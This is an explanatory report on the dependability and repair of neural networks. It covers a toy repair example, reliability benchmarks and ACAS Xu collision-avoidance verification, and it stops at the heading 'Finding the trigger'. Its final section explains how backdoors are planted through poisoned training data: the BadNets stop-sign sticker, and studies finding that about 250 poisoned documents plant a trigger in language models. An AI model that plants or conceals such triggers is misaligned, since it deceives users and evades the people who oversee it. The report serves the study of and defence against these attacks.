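# Reliability of neural networks as decision-making software: dependability concerns and the case for repair

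## Neural networks as decision-making software, and what it means to rely on them

A neural network is software that turns an input (a camera image, a row of figures, a typed question) into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by come from training, which adjusts them repeatedly until the outputs on a collection of examples are close to the desired ones. Banks use neural networks to spot fraud, hospitals use them in diagnosis, police forces use them to search for faces, and carmakers use them to steer cars. In each case the network makes or influences a decision that a person or a hand-written program used to make, and it can have defects just as a hand-written program can.

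Repair means changing an existing network to remove a known defect while preserving the rest of its behaviour. How far that is possible depends on how the network reaches a decision.

### From input to decision

A network consists of neurons in layers, and each neuron holds one number. The computer calculates that number by multiplying each value in the previous layer by the weight of its connection, adding up the products and adding a constant, the bias. In the hidden layers, which lie between input and output, it then applies an activation function to the sum. A very common one, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The output layer has one neuron per option and no ReLU, and the decision is the option whose neuron holds the highest number.

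*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives an example network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, two outputs, and biases of zero. For the input (0, 1), the survey's weights produce sums of 1, −2 and 1 in the first hidden layer, which ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 1. The sums in the second hidden layer are 3, −2 and 8, which become 3, 0 and 8. To complete the example, suppose the final weights are 2, 1 and 0 for the first option and −1, 0 and 1 for the second. The first option scores 2×3 = 6 and the second scores −3 + 8 = 5, so the network picks the first.

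Suppose the first option is wrong for this input. Raising the final weight between the third hidden neuron and the second option from 1 to 1.2 is enough to repair the error.

| Input | Scores before | Decision | Scores after | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 6 and 5 | first | 6 and 6.6 | second |
| (0, 0.5) | 3 and 2.5 | first | 3 and 3.3 | second |
| (1, 0) | 28 and −8 | first | 28 and −8 | first |

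The change corrects the decision on (0, 1), but it also flips the decision on (0, 0.5), which may have been right before. The decision on (1, 0) stays the same because the third hidden neuron outputs zero for that input, so the altered weight has no effect. This network has 21 weights, so a person can trace such side effects by hand. Even a fairly small working network has thousands of weights, and large language models have many billions.

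### How a network differs from a conventional program

A conventional program for braking a car might contain a rule such as "if the obstacle is nearer than 20 metres, brake". A reviewer can find the line, ask whether 20 is the right number, change it to 30 and predict the effect. A network has no such line. The value 1.2 in the example above doesn't represent anything in particular, and it determines the decision only in combination with the other twenty weights.

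There is also no complete specification to check the network against. Nobody can fully describe what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, so developers train the network on examples, which stand in for the specification. On inputs unlike any of those examples, the network's behavior is an unplanned result of training. Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) note in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* that the decision logic lies partly in the source code and partly in the training phase and the structure of the network, so the network can be wrong even when the code has no bugs.

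Specifications of ordinary software contain mistakes too, and no one can test a large program on every possible input. The sharper difference is in diagnosis. A programmer can trace a wrong output back through the lines of code that produced it. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022) observe in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* that a network's wrong decision may be the collective result of all its neurons, and that blaming all of them is unhelpful.

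The two main ways to check a neural network are verification and testing. Both work better when engineers have specified a property, meaning a precise requirement on the outputs for a stated set of inputs. Verification tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the set or to find an input that violates it. Testing runs the network on many inputs and checks the results. Huang and colleagues explain that verification is NP-hard even for simple properties, so no known method avoids an explosive growth in computing time in the worst cases. The verification techniques they surveyed either worked on small networks or gave approximate bounds. Testing, they explain, can be used on large networks but proves nothing about the inputs that were not tried.

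### What "dependable" means

Engineers had to settle what it means to rely on a computer long before deep learning. The standard vocabulary comes from Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. They define dependability as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". It takes in several attributes:

- reliability, the continuity of correct service
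- availability, the readiness for correct service
- safety, the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings
- integrity, the absence of improper alterations to the system
- maintainability, the ability to undergo modifications and repairs

Security overlaps with these: it combines availability and integrity with confidentiality.

These attributes can pull against each other. A car that stops whenever its software is unsure is very safe and hardly ever available.

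Since every real system fails sometimes, Avižienis and colleagues add a second definition that serves as a test, under which a system is dependable if it avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. No neural network of any size is right every time, so somebody has to decide which failures are tolerable and how many. Somebody then has to produce the evidence, because the first definition requires trust to be justified. Avižienis and colleagues define trust itself as accepted dependence, and note that the acceptance may be unthinking or even unwilling. For example, a pedestrian who steps in front of a car steered by a network depends on that network without having chosen to.

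Three further terms describe how things go wrong. A fault is the cause; an error is the part of the system's state that may lead to trouble; a failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. Take an imaginary pedestrian detector whose weights give too low a score to people under umbrellas. The weights contain the fault, and on dry days it lies dormant. One wet evening a woman with an umbrella crosses the road, and the low score that results is an error. If a radar sensor triggers the brakes anyway, the error goes no further. Otherwise the car does not slow down, and that is a failure. (For the braking software, the detector's wrong answer counts as a fault from outside, so the chain can start again one level up.)

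The 2004 definition of a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error is usefully loose. In the umbrella case, one engineer might point to the weights, another to a training set with no rainy photographs, and a third to a requirements document that never mentioned rain. All three answers are reasonable, and the choice between them matters a good deal for repair. Below, "defect" is an everyday word for a fault.

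Avižienis and colleagues sort the remedies into four groups: preventing faults, tolerating them, removing them, and forecasting how many remain and what they will do. Repairing a system in service is fault removal during use. For fault removal during development, they prescribe checking the system against its required properties, diagnosing the fault, correcting it, and then checking again for undesired consequences, because removing one fault can introduce another. They were writing about conventional hardware and software, but the toy network above suggests that this risk applies at least as strongly to weights.

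### Where the defect sits

Humbatova and colleagues examined 1,059 bug reports, code changes and forum discussions, interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners, and then asked another 21 which kinds of fault they had encountered. The faults they found span the whole process of building a network and often originate outside the weights.

Faults in training data were the most common, and 95% of the 21 respondents had encountered them. These faults included too few examples, barely represented classes and wrong labels. Most of those who rated them called them critical (61%) and said they took a lot of effort to find and fix (78%). The survey is small, but no other kind of fault in it came close on severity or effort. An engineer interviewed for *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (Zohra and Johnson, 2025) had a typical case. A network that identified names did especially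 badly on names that sounded as if they came from a certain ethnic group, so the engineer found more datasets rich in such names and retrained it.

The stated goal can also be wrong. Training works by reducing a loss function, a formula that scores how far the outputs are from the wanted ones, and 65% of the surveyed developers had met faults in it. One interviewee described needing a more balanced formula than one that led the network to predict a single class very well at the expense of the others. In such a case, training works correctly but toward the wrong goal. Avižienis and colleagues would call this a specification fault, because the system meets its specification but users cannot accept the result.

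The software around the network can also be faulty. Another interviewee's program loaded images with the colour channels in the wrong place in the data, but it ran without reporting an error, and the developer never understood how it could run.

Defects in the weights usually result from one of these earlier mistakes or from an attack. Because the weights determine the network's behaviour, they are a natural place to intervene, but sometimes a poor one. If an engineer adjusted a network to cope with scrambled colours, for example, it would fail once a colleague fixed the image-loading code. Repairing the weights also leaves bad training data in place, so the next training run could reintroduce the defect.

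### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

Developers most often measure a network's quality by its accuracy, the share of test inputs it gets right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this measure can miss. The benchmark, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, tests language models, the networks behind chat assistants, on 544 questions that people find easy. In one, the model is shown some coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants.

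Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer now and a wrong one a minute later. Kelly and colleagues therefore scored 18 models in several ways. The five best were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try and reached 100% on a lenient score that allows four tries. The same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%, on a strict score that credits a family of four variants only if the model gets all four right on every repeated try. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ran from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The models are therefore nearly always able to answer correctly, but they don't do so consistently.

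The 86% is weak evidence of how often a chat assistant mishandles ordinary requests, because the exam concentrates on known weaknesses. Each family started from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong during May and June 2026. The comparison between scores is more reliable because the same models answered the same questions.

If the strict score takes four tries at each of four variants, a family requires sixteen right answers. A model that was right 97% of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random, would get all sixteen in only about 61% of families (0.97^16). The best models do much better than that, so their mistakes must cluster in particular families. Kelly and colleagues report one such cluster in visual perception, which accounts for 73% of wrong answers and where extra reasoning time helps far less than it does on text. This is mildly good news for anyone hoping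 to repair a network, because clustered mistakes look like defects that someone could find.

An AI agent's average score can be stable even when its results on individual tests vary. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) ran each test three times on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. The agents' overall scores had a correlation of at least 0.98 between repeats, yet only 80% of individual tests gave the same verdict all three times. A buyer can use the average to choose between two agents, but it is much less useful for predicting whether an agent will complete a particular task.

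Small error rates also add up. Rojas (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most tasks that have many steps. If each step depends on the last and nothing catches a mistake, the chance of completing the task falls below one half after 17 steps at 96% accuracy and 35 steps at 98%.

Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, whether the result is a misfiled photograph or a collision, and it counts only mistakes on the test set. A defect barely affects accuracy if it appears only on one input in a million, for a small group of people, or when an attacker triggers it.

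### Three kinds of defect, and the repair problem

The defects that matter most for dependability are barely visible. A network behaves unsafely when some inputs lead to an output that a safety requirement forbids. It has a security weakness when an outsider can steer its decisions, for example through a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants during training and later activates with a special input pattern, called the trigger. A network has an unjust impact when its decisions or mistakes harm some groups more than others.

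Sun and colleagues tested a search-based repair method called CARE on safety, backdoors and fairness, and they measure each with a number. For safety, it is the share of inputs that violate the requirement. For backdoors, it is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the output the attacker wants. For fairness, it is the difference between groups in the chance of a given decision. They count a network as having the desired property if the number stays within a chosen threshold. This is practical, but it means a network can satisfy a requirement and still sometimes violate it. A violation rate under 1% may be fine for a film recommender, but Sun and colleagues say that all the safety properties must hold strictly for a system that keeps aircraft apart.

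With a property in hand, they state the repair problem as follows. Given a network N, a space of inputs S and a property that N violates, construct a network M that satisfies the property on S and differs from N as little as possible. They measure the difference as

$$P(N(x) \neq M(x)),$$

the probability that the two networks decide differently on the same input x. Both halves of the definition are necessary. Without the second, a car that never moves would count as a successful repair of one that sometimes hits things.

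The formula treats all changed decisions alike, but to a user it matters whether a change is a correction or a regression, meaning an input that the old network handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of all test inputs that regress. Accuracy is not a substitute for either measure. If a network makes 50 mistakes on 1,000 test inputs before repair and 50 after, 40 of them new, its accuracy is 95% both times, but at least 80 decisions have changed and the negative flip rate is 4%. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues measure distance by the difference in accuracy, which would be zero in this example.

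### The argument for repair, and the doubts about it

The usual response to a misbehaving network is to train it again with more data. Sun and colleagues grant that this is natural and often effective, but object that retraining a network in real use can be difficult and expensive. It may also be impossible, because many organisations adopt networks that somebody else trained and may never have held the original data, while others have since deleted it. Their more serious objection is that retraining does not guarantee that the unwanted behaviour has gone, whereas a programmer who fixes a bug can be reasonably certain that it has. Making a small, deliberate change to the existing weights to achieve a stated property, then checking that property, should cost less, preserve more of the good behaviour and show more clearly whether the defect has been fixed.

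Each step of this argument has weak points. The clear answer comes from the check, and a retrained network can go through the same check. A test gives no guarantee for the repaired network either, and a proof is subject to the limits on verification. Keeping the change small depends on fault localisation, the search for the weights, neurons or layers that contribute most to the defect. If the defect is spread across the whole network, there may be no small part to change. Because every weight is used for many inputs, even a small change can affect decisions that nobody thought to test, as in the (0, 0.5) row of the table.

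Repair also requires someone to have noticed the defect and be able to specify it exactly. This is easier for a rule about aircraft than for an instruction like "count the mugs correctly".

Zohra and Johnson heard more practical doubts, though their evidence is anecdotal. They had interviewed only four people at that stage, all academic researchers, one of whom also had industry experience. The interviewees complained that their current tools can detect that something is wrong but seldom show why. Asked about a single tool that would test, debug and repair a network automatically, one thought it would be hard to maintain as data and uses change. Another worried that the more such a tool does, the more assumptions it requires, and the sooner one of them proves false.

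### What else an operator can do

Repair competes with several other responses to a known defect:

- Retraining, either from the start or from the existing weights (fine-tuning), usually with added or reweighted data. It can deal with a cause that lies in the data. It may also shift any weight in the network, so all the old behaviour needs testing again.
- Rolling back to an earlier version. This is fast, provided the earlier version lacks the defect, and it brings back whatever was wrong with that version.
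- Adding a guard, a separate piece of software that checks inputs or outputs and overrides the network when necessary. The defect stays in the weights. The guard has to recognise the bad cases, which can be nearly as hard as the network's own task.
- Restricting use, for example to daylight or to cases that a person reviews. Avižienis and colleagues call a reduced service of this sort a degraded mode.
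- Withdrawing the system, which ends the failures and the service together.

An operator can combine these options. Avižienis and colleagues note that in conventional maintenance, engineers often isolate a fault first with a patch or workaround and remove it later. The operator of a network could likewise restrict it on the day the defect is discovered, then spend weeks retraining or repairing it. Whichever option the operator chooses, any existing safety case (the structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use) was made for the system before the change, so someone has to work out how much of it still holds.

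## An aircraft collision-avoidance network that gave unsafe advice

Distances, angles and speeds are numbers, so engineers can write exact requirements for keeping two aircraft apart, as they have for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu tracks a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and advises its own aircraft whether to turn. An experimental version uses neural networks. Bak and Tran (2022) note in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that attempts to analyse this version have prompted much of the research on verification.

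### Why 45 networks replaced a table

The original design of ACAS Xu uses a table of scores instead of a neural network. Its designers calculated in advance how good each possible advisory would be in each of 120 million situations and stored the results. In flight, the system finds the stored situation nearest to the real one and issues the advisory with the best score. According to Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, the full table took up hundreds of gigabytes, and more than 2 gigabytes even after the designers thinned it out. That is too much for certified aircraft computers, and certifying new ones is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the scores in 2.4 megabytes. But the network took 50 times as long to run as the table, and it chose a different advisory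 in 2% of the stored situations (about 2.4 million).

To recover the speed, they divided the job among 45 small networks. The system picks one of the 45 according to the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds). The chosen network has five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder, as an angle in radians from the aircraft's own heading
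- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own heading, also in radians
- v_own, the aircraft's own speed in feet per second
- v_int, the intruder's speed in feet per second

Its five outputs are scores for the five possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. In the version researchers usually verify, each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and about 13,000 weights and biases, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

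Julian and colleagues tested a slightly smaller version (270 ReLUs per network) in 10 million simulated encounters. Their first set of 45 networks led to 25% more near collisions than the table. After they improved the training data, the rate fell to 1.45 per 10,000 encounters, about the same as the table's 1.47. They suggest verification as a way to cover the states that simulations miss.

### Three properties, and which networks violate them

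Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, formulated ten properties for these networks and tried to prove each one. Property 3 concerns a head-on encounter. If the intruder is directly ahead and coming closer, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". With *s* for a score, the property requires that whenever

$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad -0.06 \le \theta \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10,\quad v_{own} \ge 980,\quad v_{int} \ge 960,$$

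some turn scores lower than "clear":

$$s_{clear} > \min(s_{weak\ left},\ s_{weak\ right},\ s_{strong\ left},\ s_{strong\ right}).$$

Property 2 concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower. Here "clear" must not be the worst option, so whenever

$$\rho \ge 55947.691,\quad v_{own} \ge 1145,\quad v_{int} \le 60,$$

"clear" must not have the highest score.

Property 8 applies to a single network, the one for a previous advisory of "weak left" and 100 seconds until the aircraft lose vertical separation. If the intruder is behind and to the right, flying in roughly the same direction, the network must advise "clear" or repeat "weak left". The input ranges are

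$$0 \le \rho \le 60760,\quad -\pi \le \theta \le -0.75\pi,\quad -0.1 \le \psi \le 0.1,\quad 600 \le v_{own}, v_{int} \le 1200.$$

Some of the 2017 runs ended without an answer, but three verification tools have since settled all 186 combinations of property and network. The property holds in 139 of them and fails in 47. These results come from an annual contest for such tools, reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

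| Property | Requirement | 2017 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: "clear" scores at most 1,500 | Holds on 41 networks, no answer on 4 | Holds on all 45 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear" is not the worst option | Violated on 35 of 36 | Violated on 39 of 45 |
| 3 | Head-on intruder: not "clear" | Holds on all 42 tried | Violated on 3 of 45 |
| 4 | Slower intruder directly ahead: not "clear" | Holds on all 42 tried | Violated on 3 of 45 |
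| 5, 6, 9, 10 | One stated advisory in a stated region (one network each) | Hold | Hold |
| 7 | No strong turn when vertical separation will last 100 seconds (one network) | No answer | Violated |
| 8 | "Clear" or "weak left" again (one network) | Violated | Violated |

(The contest's results do not label each case, so the last column assumes that the cases run in order of property and then of network. The totals fit.)

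Some of these violations are worse than others. Katz and colleagues report that the violations of property 2 later turned out to be acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn advisory, "clear" can score worst even when the intruder is far away. The three networks that violate properties 3 and 4 are the three that Katz and colleagues had left out. These networks handle encounters in which the last advisory was "clear" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least another minute, so "clear" is probably the right advice.

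Properties 7 and 8 are more worrying. In both cases the network orders a turn that the requirement forbids, although the aircraft have 100 seconds of vertical separation left. For property 8, the counterexample confirmed a disagreement with the original table that had already shown up in simulations, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to deal with it. (Other researchers, including Sun and colleagues, have since used these networks to test repair methods.)

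### How a verifier proves a property

To check property 3, a verifier searches for a counterexample, an input within the stated ranges that gives "clear" the lowest score.

The ReLUs make this difficult. Everything else in the network is multiplication by fixed weights and addition, so without ReLUs the search would reduce to a list of linear inequalities, which computers solve quickly, usually with the simplex method. Each ReLU is either on, passing its sum through unchanged, or off, outputting zero, and it is linear in either state. A verifier could therefore set every ReLU to on or off, solve the resulting linear problem, and repeat for every other pattern. If no pattern yields a counterexample, the property holds.

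The number of patterns doubles with every ReLU, so ten ReLUs have 1,024 patterns. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and about 2 × 10^90 patterns, too many for any computer to try.

Verifiers get around this by calculating bounds. Katz and colleagues use a tiny example network with one input x, two ReLUs and the output

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

Suppose that x lies between −1 and 1, and that the property to prove is y ≤ 1.5.

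1. Without any splitting, the first ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1. So does the second's, because −x also lies between −1 and 1. The output y is therefore between 0 and 2, which does not prove the property.
2. Now split on the first ReLU and suppose it is on. Then x lies between 0 and 1, so −x is never positive and the second ReLU outputs 0. That leaves y = x, which is at most 1.
3. Suppose instead that the first ReLU is off. Then x lies between −1 and 0, the first ReLU outputs 0, and y = −x, which is again at most 1.

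Both cases stay below 1.5, so the property holds. The first bound was too loose because it allowed both ReLUs to output 1 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1. A single split also settled the state of the other ReLU, so checking all four patterns was unnecessary.

Better bounds can make even that split unnecessary. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. The two lines sum to 1, so y ≤ 1. The best current tools use graphics processors to propagate linear bounds like these through the whole network, and split only where the bounds are too loose. A straight line always overestimates a ReLU somewhere, and in a deep network the excess builds up from layer to layer. Since ACAS Xu has only five inputs, a tool can also tighten the bounds by dividing the input ranges into smaller pieces. This works much less well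 for an image with thousands of pixels.

Katz and colleagues delayed the splits differently. Their algorithm, Reluplex, extends simplex to allow values that temporarily break the ReLU rule, then fixes them one at a time. To find an x between 0 and 1 that makes y at least 0.5 in the example network, Reluplex starts with every value at zero. It raises y to 0.5, then raises the first ReLU's output to match, then that ReLU's incoming sum, then x. Finally, it sets the second ReLU's sum to −0.5, which makes all the values consistent and gives x = 0.5 without any splits. On the real networks, Reluplex split a ReLU only after fixing it five times, and splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. Property 3 took 52,080 splits across 42 networks, or about 1,240 each.

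### Why some networks defeat every known method

Finding a counterexample is an NP-complete problem, which means it is among the hardest problems whose proposed answers a computer can check quickly. Here, running the network once shows whether a proposed input violates the property.

To show that finding one is hard, Katz and colleagues translate a famous puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle consists of true-or-false variables and a list of conditions, each of the form "at least one of these three statements is true", and the task is to find values that satisfy every condition. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not q" becomes 1 − q. A single ReLU can then test a condition on three statements:

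$$c = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)\big).$$

If all three are false, the ReLU outputs 1 and c is 0. If at least one is true, the ReLU outputs 0 and c is 1. The network adds up c for all n conditions, and the property to verify is that the total always stays below n. Any counterexample solves the puzzle. (The inputs could also take values such as 0.5, so the full construction has extra ReLUs that keep each input very close to 0 or 1.)

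A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and through 3-SAT every problem in NP. No known method can do this, though many cases are much easier than the worst ones. The 2026 contest included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four of the tools solved all 100.

### What verifiers can handle now

ACAS Xu was hard to verify in 2017. Reluplex needed about 50 hours to prove property 6 on one network, while two of the 2026 tools took 8 and 10 seconds. Reluplex never found the counterexample to property 7, but the three leading tools each found it in less than 2 seconds. The improvement comes partly from hardware and partly from better methods.

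The 2026 contest had 13 tools and 3,373 cases in its main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for it, but each property covered only small changes to the pixels of one photograph, in some cases to a single pixel.

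Other cases remain difficult even for small changes:

- On two vision transformers, a more complicated design, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties. The designers had already cut the networks down to two or three layers, and each colour value could change by only 1/255 of its range.
- On six image networks that researchers had trained specially to resist small changes, it settled 38 of 60 cases. The organisers had deliberately included many hard ones.
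- For text, the contest's safeNLP benchmark used small classifiers with 128 hidden neurons, which sort sentences that a larger language model has already turned into numbers. That is a very long way from verifying a chat assistant.

Verifiers are software and can have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one wrong verdict or failed to back up a claimed violation with a valid counterexample. One tool did this 955 times, largely because of a last-minute bug, and α,β-CROWN did it once. A mistaken claim that a property holds is harder to catch than a mistaken claim of a violation, which anyone can check by running the network on the supposed counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported that all 200 properties held, 77 more than the winner could prove, and it received full marks because no other tool had found a counterexample. ACT may be right, but the benchmark's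 designers warn that the test may fail to expose faulty verifiers because they had removed most images with known counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that other software can check.

### What the proof leaves out

The usefulness of a proof depends on the property proved. Property 3 covers head-on encounters, but only when the two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more. They will pass or collide within a second, before the next advisory is due. Even if the aircraft starts a strong turn immediately, it will have moved sideways by only about 20 feet. The property also allows a turn in either direction, including the wrong one. It is a sensible check, since a network that advised "clear" here would be badly broken, but a network could pass it and still be useless at avoiding collisions. Property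 4 is more informative because it covers encounters in which the aircraft have roughly 3 to 9 seconds left.

Most proofs also treat a network's calculations as exact, but a real computer rounds every result, which can change the advisory when two scores are nearly equal. The verifier may round as well. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic for speed and acknowledge that their safeguards do not guarantee a correct verdict. They counted 35 violations of property 2 among 36 networks, whereas the 2026 results contain only 34 for what appear to be the same networks. Rounding may explain the discrepancy, but so could a counting error or a small difference in the network files.

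The contest's organisers now check every counterexample on one fixed version of the software, but they concede that another version could give different results in borderline cases. Verifying the rounded arithmetic itself is possible in principle, but it is a different and apparently harder problem. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) cites a proof that one form of it is PSPACE-complete, which most computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete.

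Sensor error is a more practical concern. The five inputs are estimates, so an intruder that is 1,790 feet away may enter the network as 1,810 and fall outside property 3. ACAS Xu allows for uncertainty by running the network on several likely positions of the intruder and adding up the scores, with more weight on the likelier positions. This averaging can undo the guarantee. Suppose two positions are equally likely. In the first, "clear" scores 2, "strong left" scores 1 and "strong right" scores 9. In the second, the scores for the two strong turns are swapped. If the weak turns score 9 in both, neither set of scores violates property 3, because a turn has the lowest score each time. But the averages are 2 for "clear" and at least 5 for every turn, so the system advises "clear". A property that "clear" must always have the lowest score, such as property 6, would still hold after averaging.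 To guarantee a property like property 3 for the whole system, engineers would have to verify the averaging step along with the network.

Finally, each of these properties concerns a single advisory, but avoiding a collision takes a series of them. A second after one advisory, both aircraft have moved and the system issues another, possibly from a different one of the 45 networks. Every advisory could satisfy its property and the series could still lead to a collision, for example by switching back and forth between left and right. Ruling this out requires a model of how both aircraft move. A separate annual competition, ARCH-COMP, covers problems of this kind, and Sasaki and colleagues describe it as complementary to the contest for networks alone.

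Bak and Tran did such an analysis for ACAS Xu. They used an approximate model that rounds the positions and speeds of the aircraft, and worked backwards from collisions to see how they could arise. In the system's favour, they assumed that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory instantly and flies its turns ideally, and the intruder only flies straight. Even so, they found the early neural-network version unsafe. This does not contradict the 2017 proofs, which covered one advisory at a time.

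## A traffic-sign classifier with a hidden trigger

An attacker plants a backdoor deliberately and hides it, unlike the defects in the ACAS Xu networks, which arose accidentally in training. The engineer who has to repair a backdoor therefore doesn't know which inputs to check. The standard example, from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), is a classifier of American road signs trained to recognise stop signs correctly unless they carry a certain sticker, and to report a speed limit if they do.

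### How poisoned data plants the behaviour

Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network. The customer specifies the layers and neurons, receives the finished weights, and accepts them if the network is accurate enough on a private set of test images. The customer would notice extra parts, so the attacker can't add a separate sticker detector and has to build one into the weights.

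The researchers planted the trigger by poisoning the training data. They started with 8,612 photographs of stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs, and copied some of the stop-sign photographs. They pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto each copy and labelled the copy "speed limit". Then they trained the network on the original and poisoned images together.

A poisoned stop sign differs from a clean one only in the square, and ordinary training can fit both by developing neurons that respond to the square and connecting them strongly to "speed limit". Suppose a plain stop sign scores 8 for "stop" and 2 for "speed limit", and a neuron that detects the square adds 10 to "speed limit". With the square, the scores are 8 and 12, so the network classifies the sign as a speed limit. Without it, the neuron outputs zero and its weight has no effect. Gu and colleagues found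 groups of neurons in a late layer of their networks that fired only when the trigger was present.

They repeated the attack with pictures of a bomb and a flower as triggers. All figures are percentages:

| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean stop signs | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Accuracy on clean speed limits | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
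| Accuracy on clean warning signs | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Average accuracy on clean signs | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Stickered stop signs read as speed limits | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

A customer with only clean test images cannot obtain the figures in the last row, however many images they have. The average accuracy barely changes, and it rises with the flower trigger. The bomb network's accuracy on speed limits is 12 points lower than the honest network's, which might arouse suspicion, but the customer has no honest network to compare it with.

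The attack also worked outside the dataset. Gu and colleagues stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network reported a speed limit with 95% confidence. (They then took the note down.)

Partial retraining did not remove the backdoor either. Gu and colleagues kept the layers that pick out shapes and retrained the last three on clean Swedish signs, as someone who had downloaded the network might do. The retrained network was 74.9% accurate on clean signs, slightly better than one built the same way from an original without a backdoor (72.7%). On signs with the trigger, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the network without a backdoor. When they strengthened the trigger neurons twentyfold before retraining, accuracy fell to 45.1% with the trigger and 68.3% on clean signs.

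### Planted and natural weaknesses

An attacker can also fool a network without tampering with its training, by exploiting a weakness that nobody planted. An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often invisible to people, calculated to make the network misclassify it. The attacker usually has to calculate a new change for each image, whereas a backdoor's trigger works on almost any stop sign.

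Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024) observe in *ADVREPAIR* that adjusting individual neurons on the basis of a few samples repairs simple backdoors well but works poorly against adversarial examples. A simple backdoor is a single mechanism that fault localisation can look for, whereas each adversarial attack draws on a different mixture of features, so correcting one does little about the next.

Protection against adversarial examples does not amount to protection against backdoors. The image proofs in the 2026 verification contest covered small changes to pixels, whereas a sticker replaces a whole patch of them. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples were eliminated, because networks are meant to detect features of an input and treat inputs with those features differently.

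### How much poison an attacker needs

In a test on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues' attack succeeded when backdoored images made up 10% of the training set. Nobody could control 10% of the text that language models learn from, but much of that text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish a little.

A small number of poisoned documents may be enough to plant a hidden trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began like a normal one, then gave a trigger phrase followed by several hundred random word fragments. The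 aim was to make the models produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in their input.

At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work, but 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. These models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect them. Similarly, when fine-tuning was used to plant compliance with harmful requests, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

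A likely reason is that clean text rarely contains the trigger, so it does little to counteract the poisoned documents. But in a separate experiment with a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened it.

Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant, and Anthropic cautions that the finding may not extend to more harmful behaviour or to larger models. Today's leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues showed that planting a backdoor may take little effort, but they did not test whether it survives the later training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant. They have therefore not shown that anyone could reach the users of a finished product this way.

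### Finding the trigger

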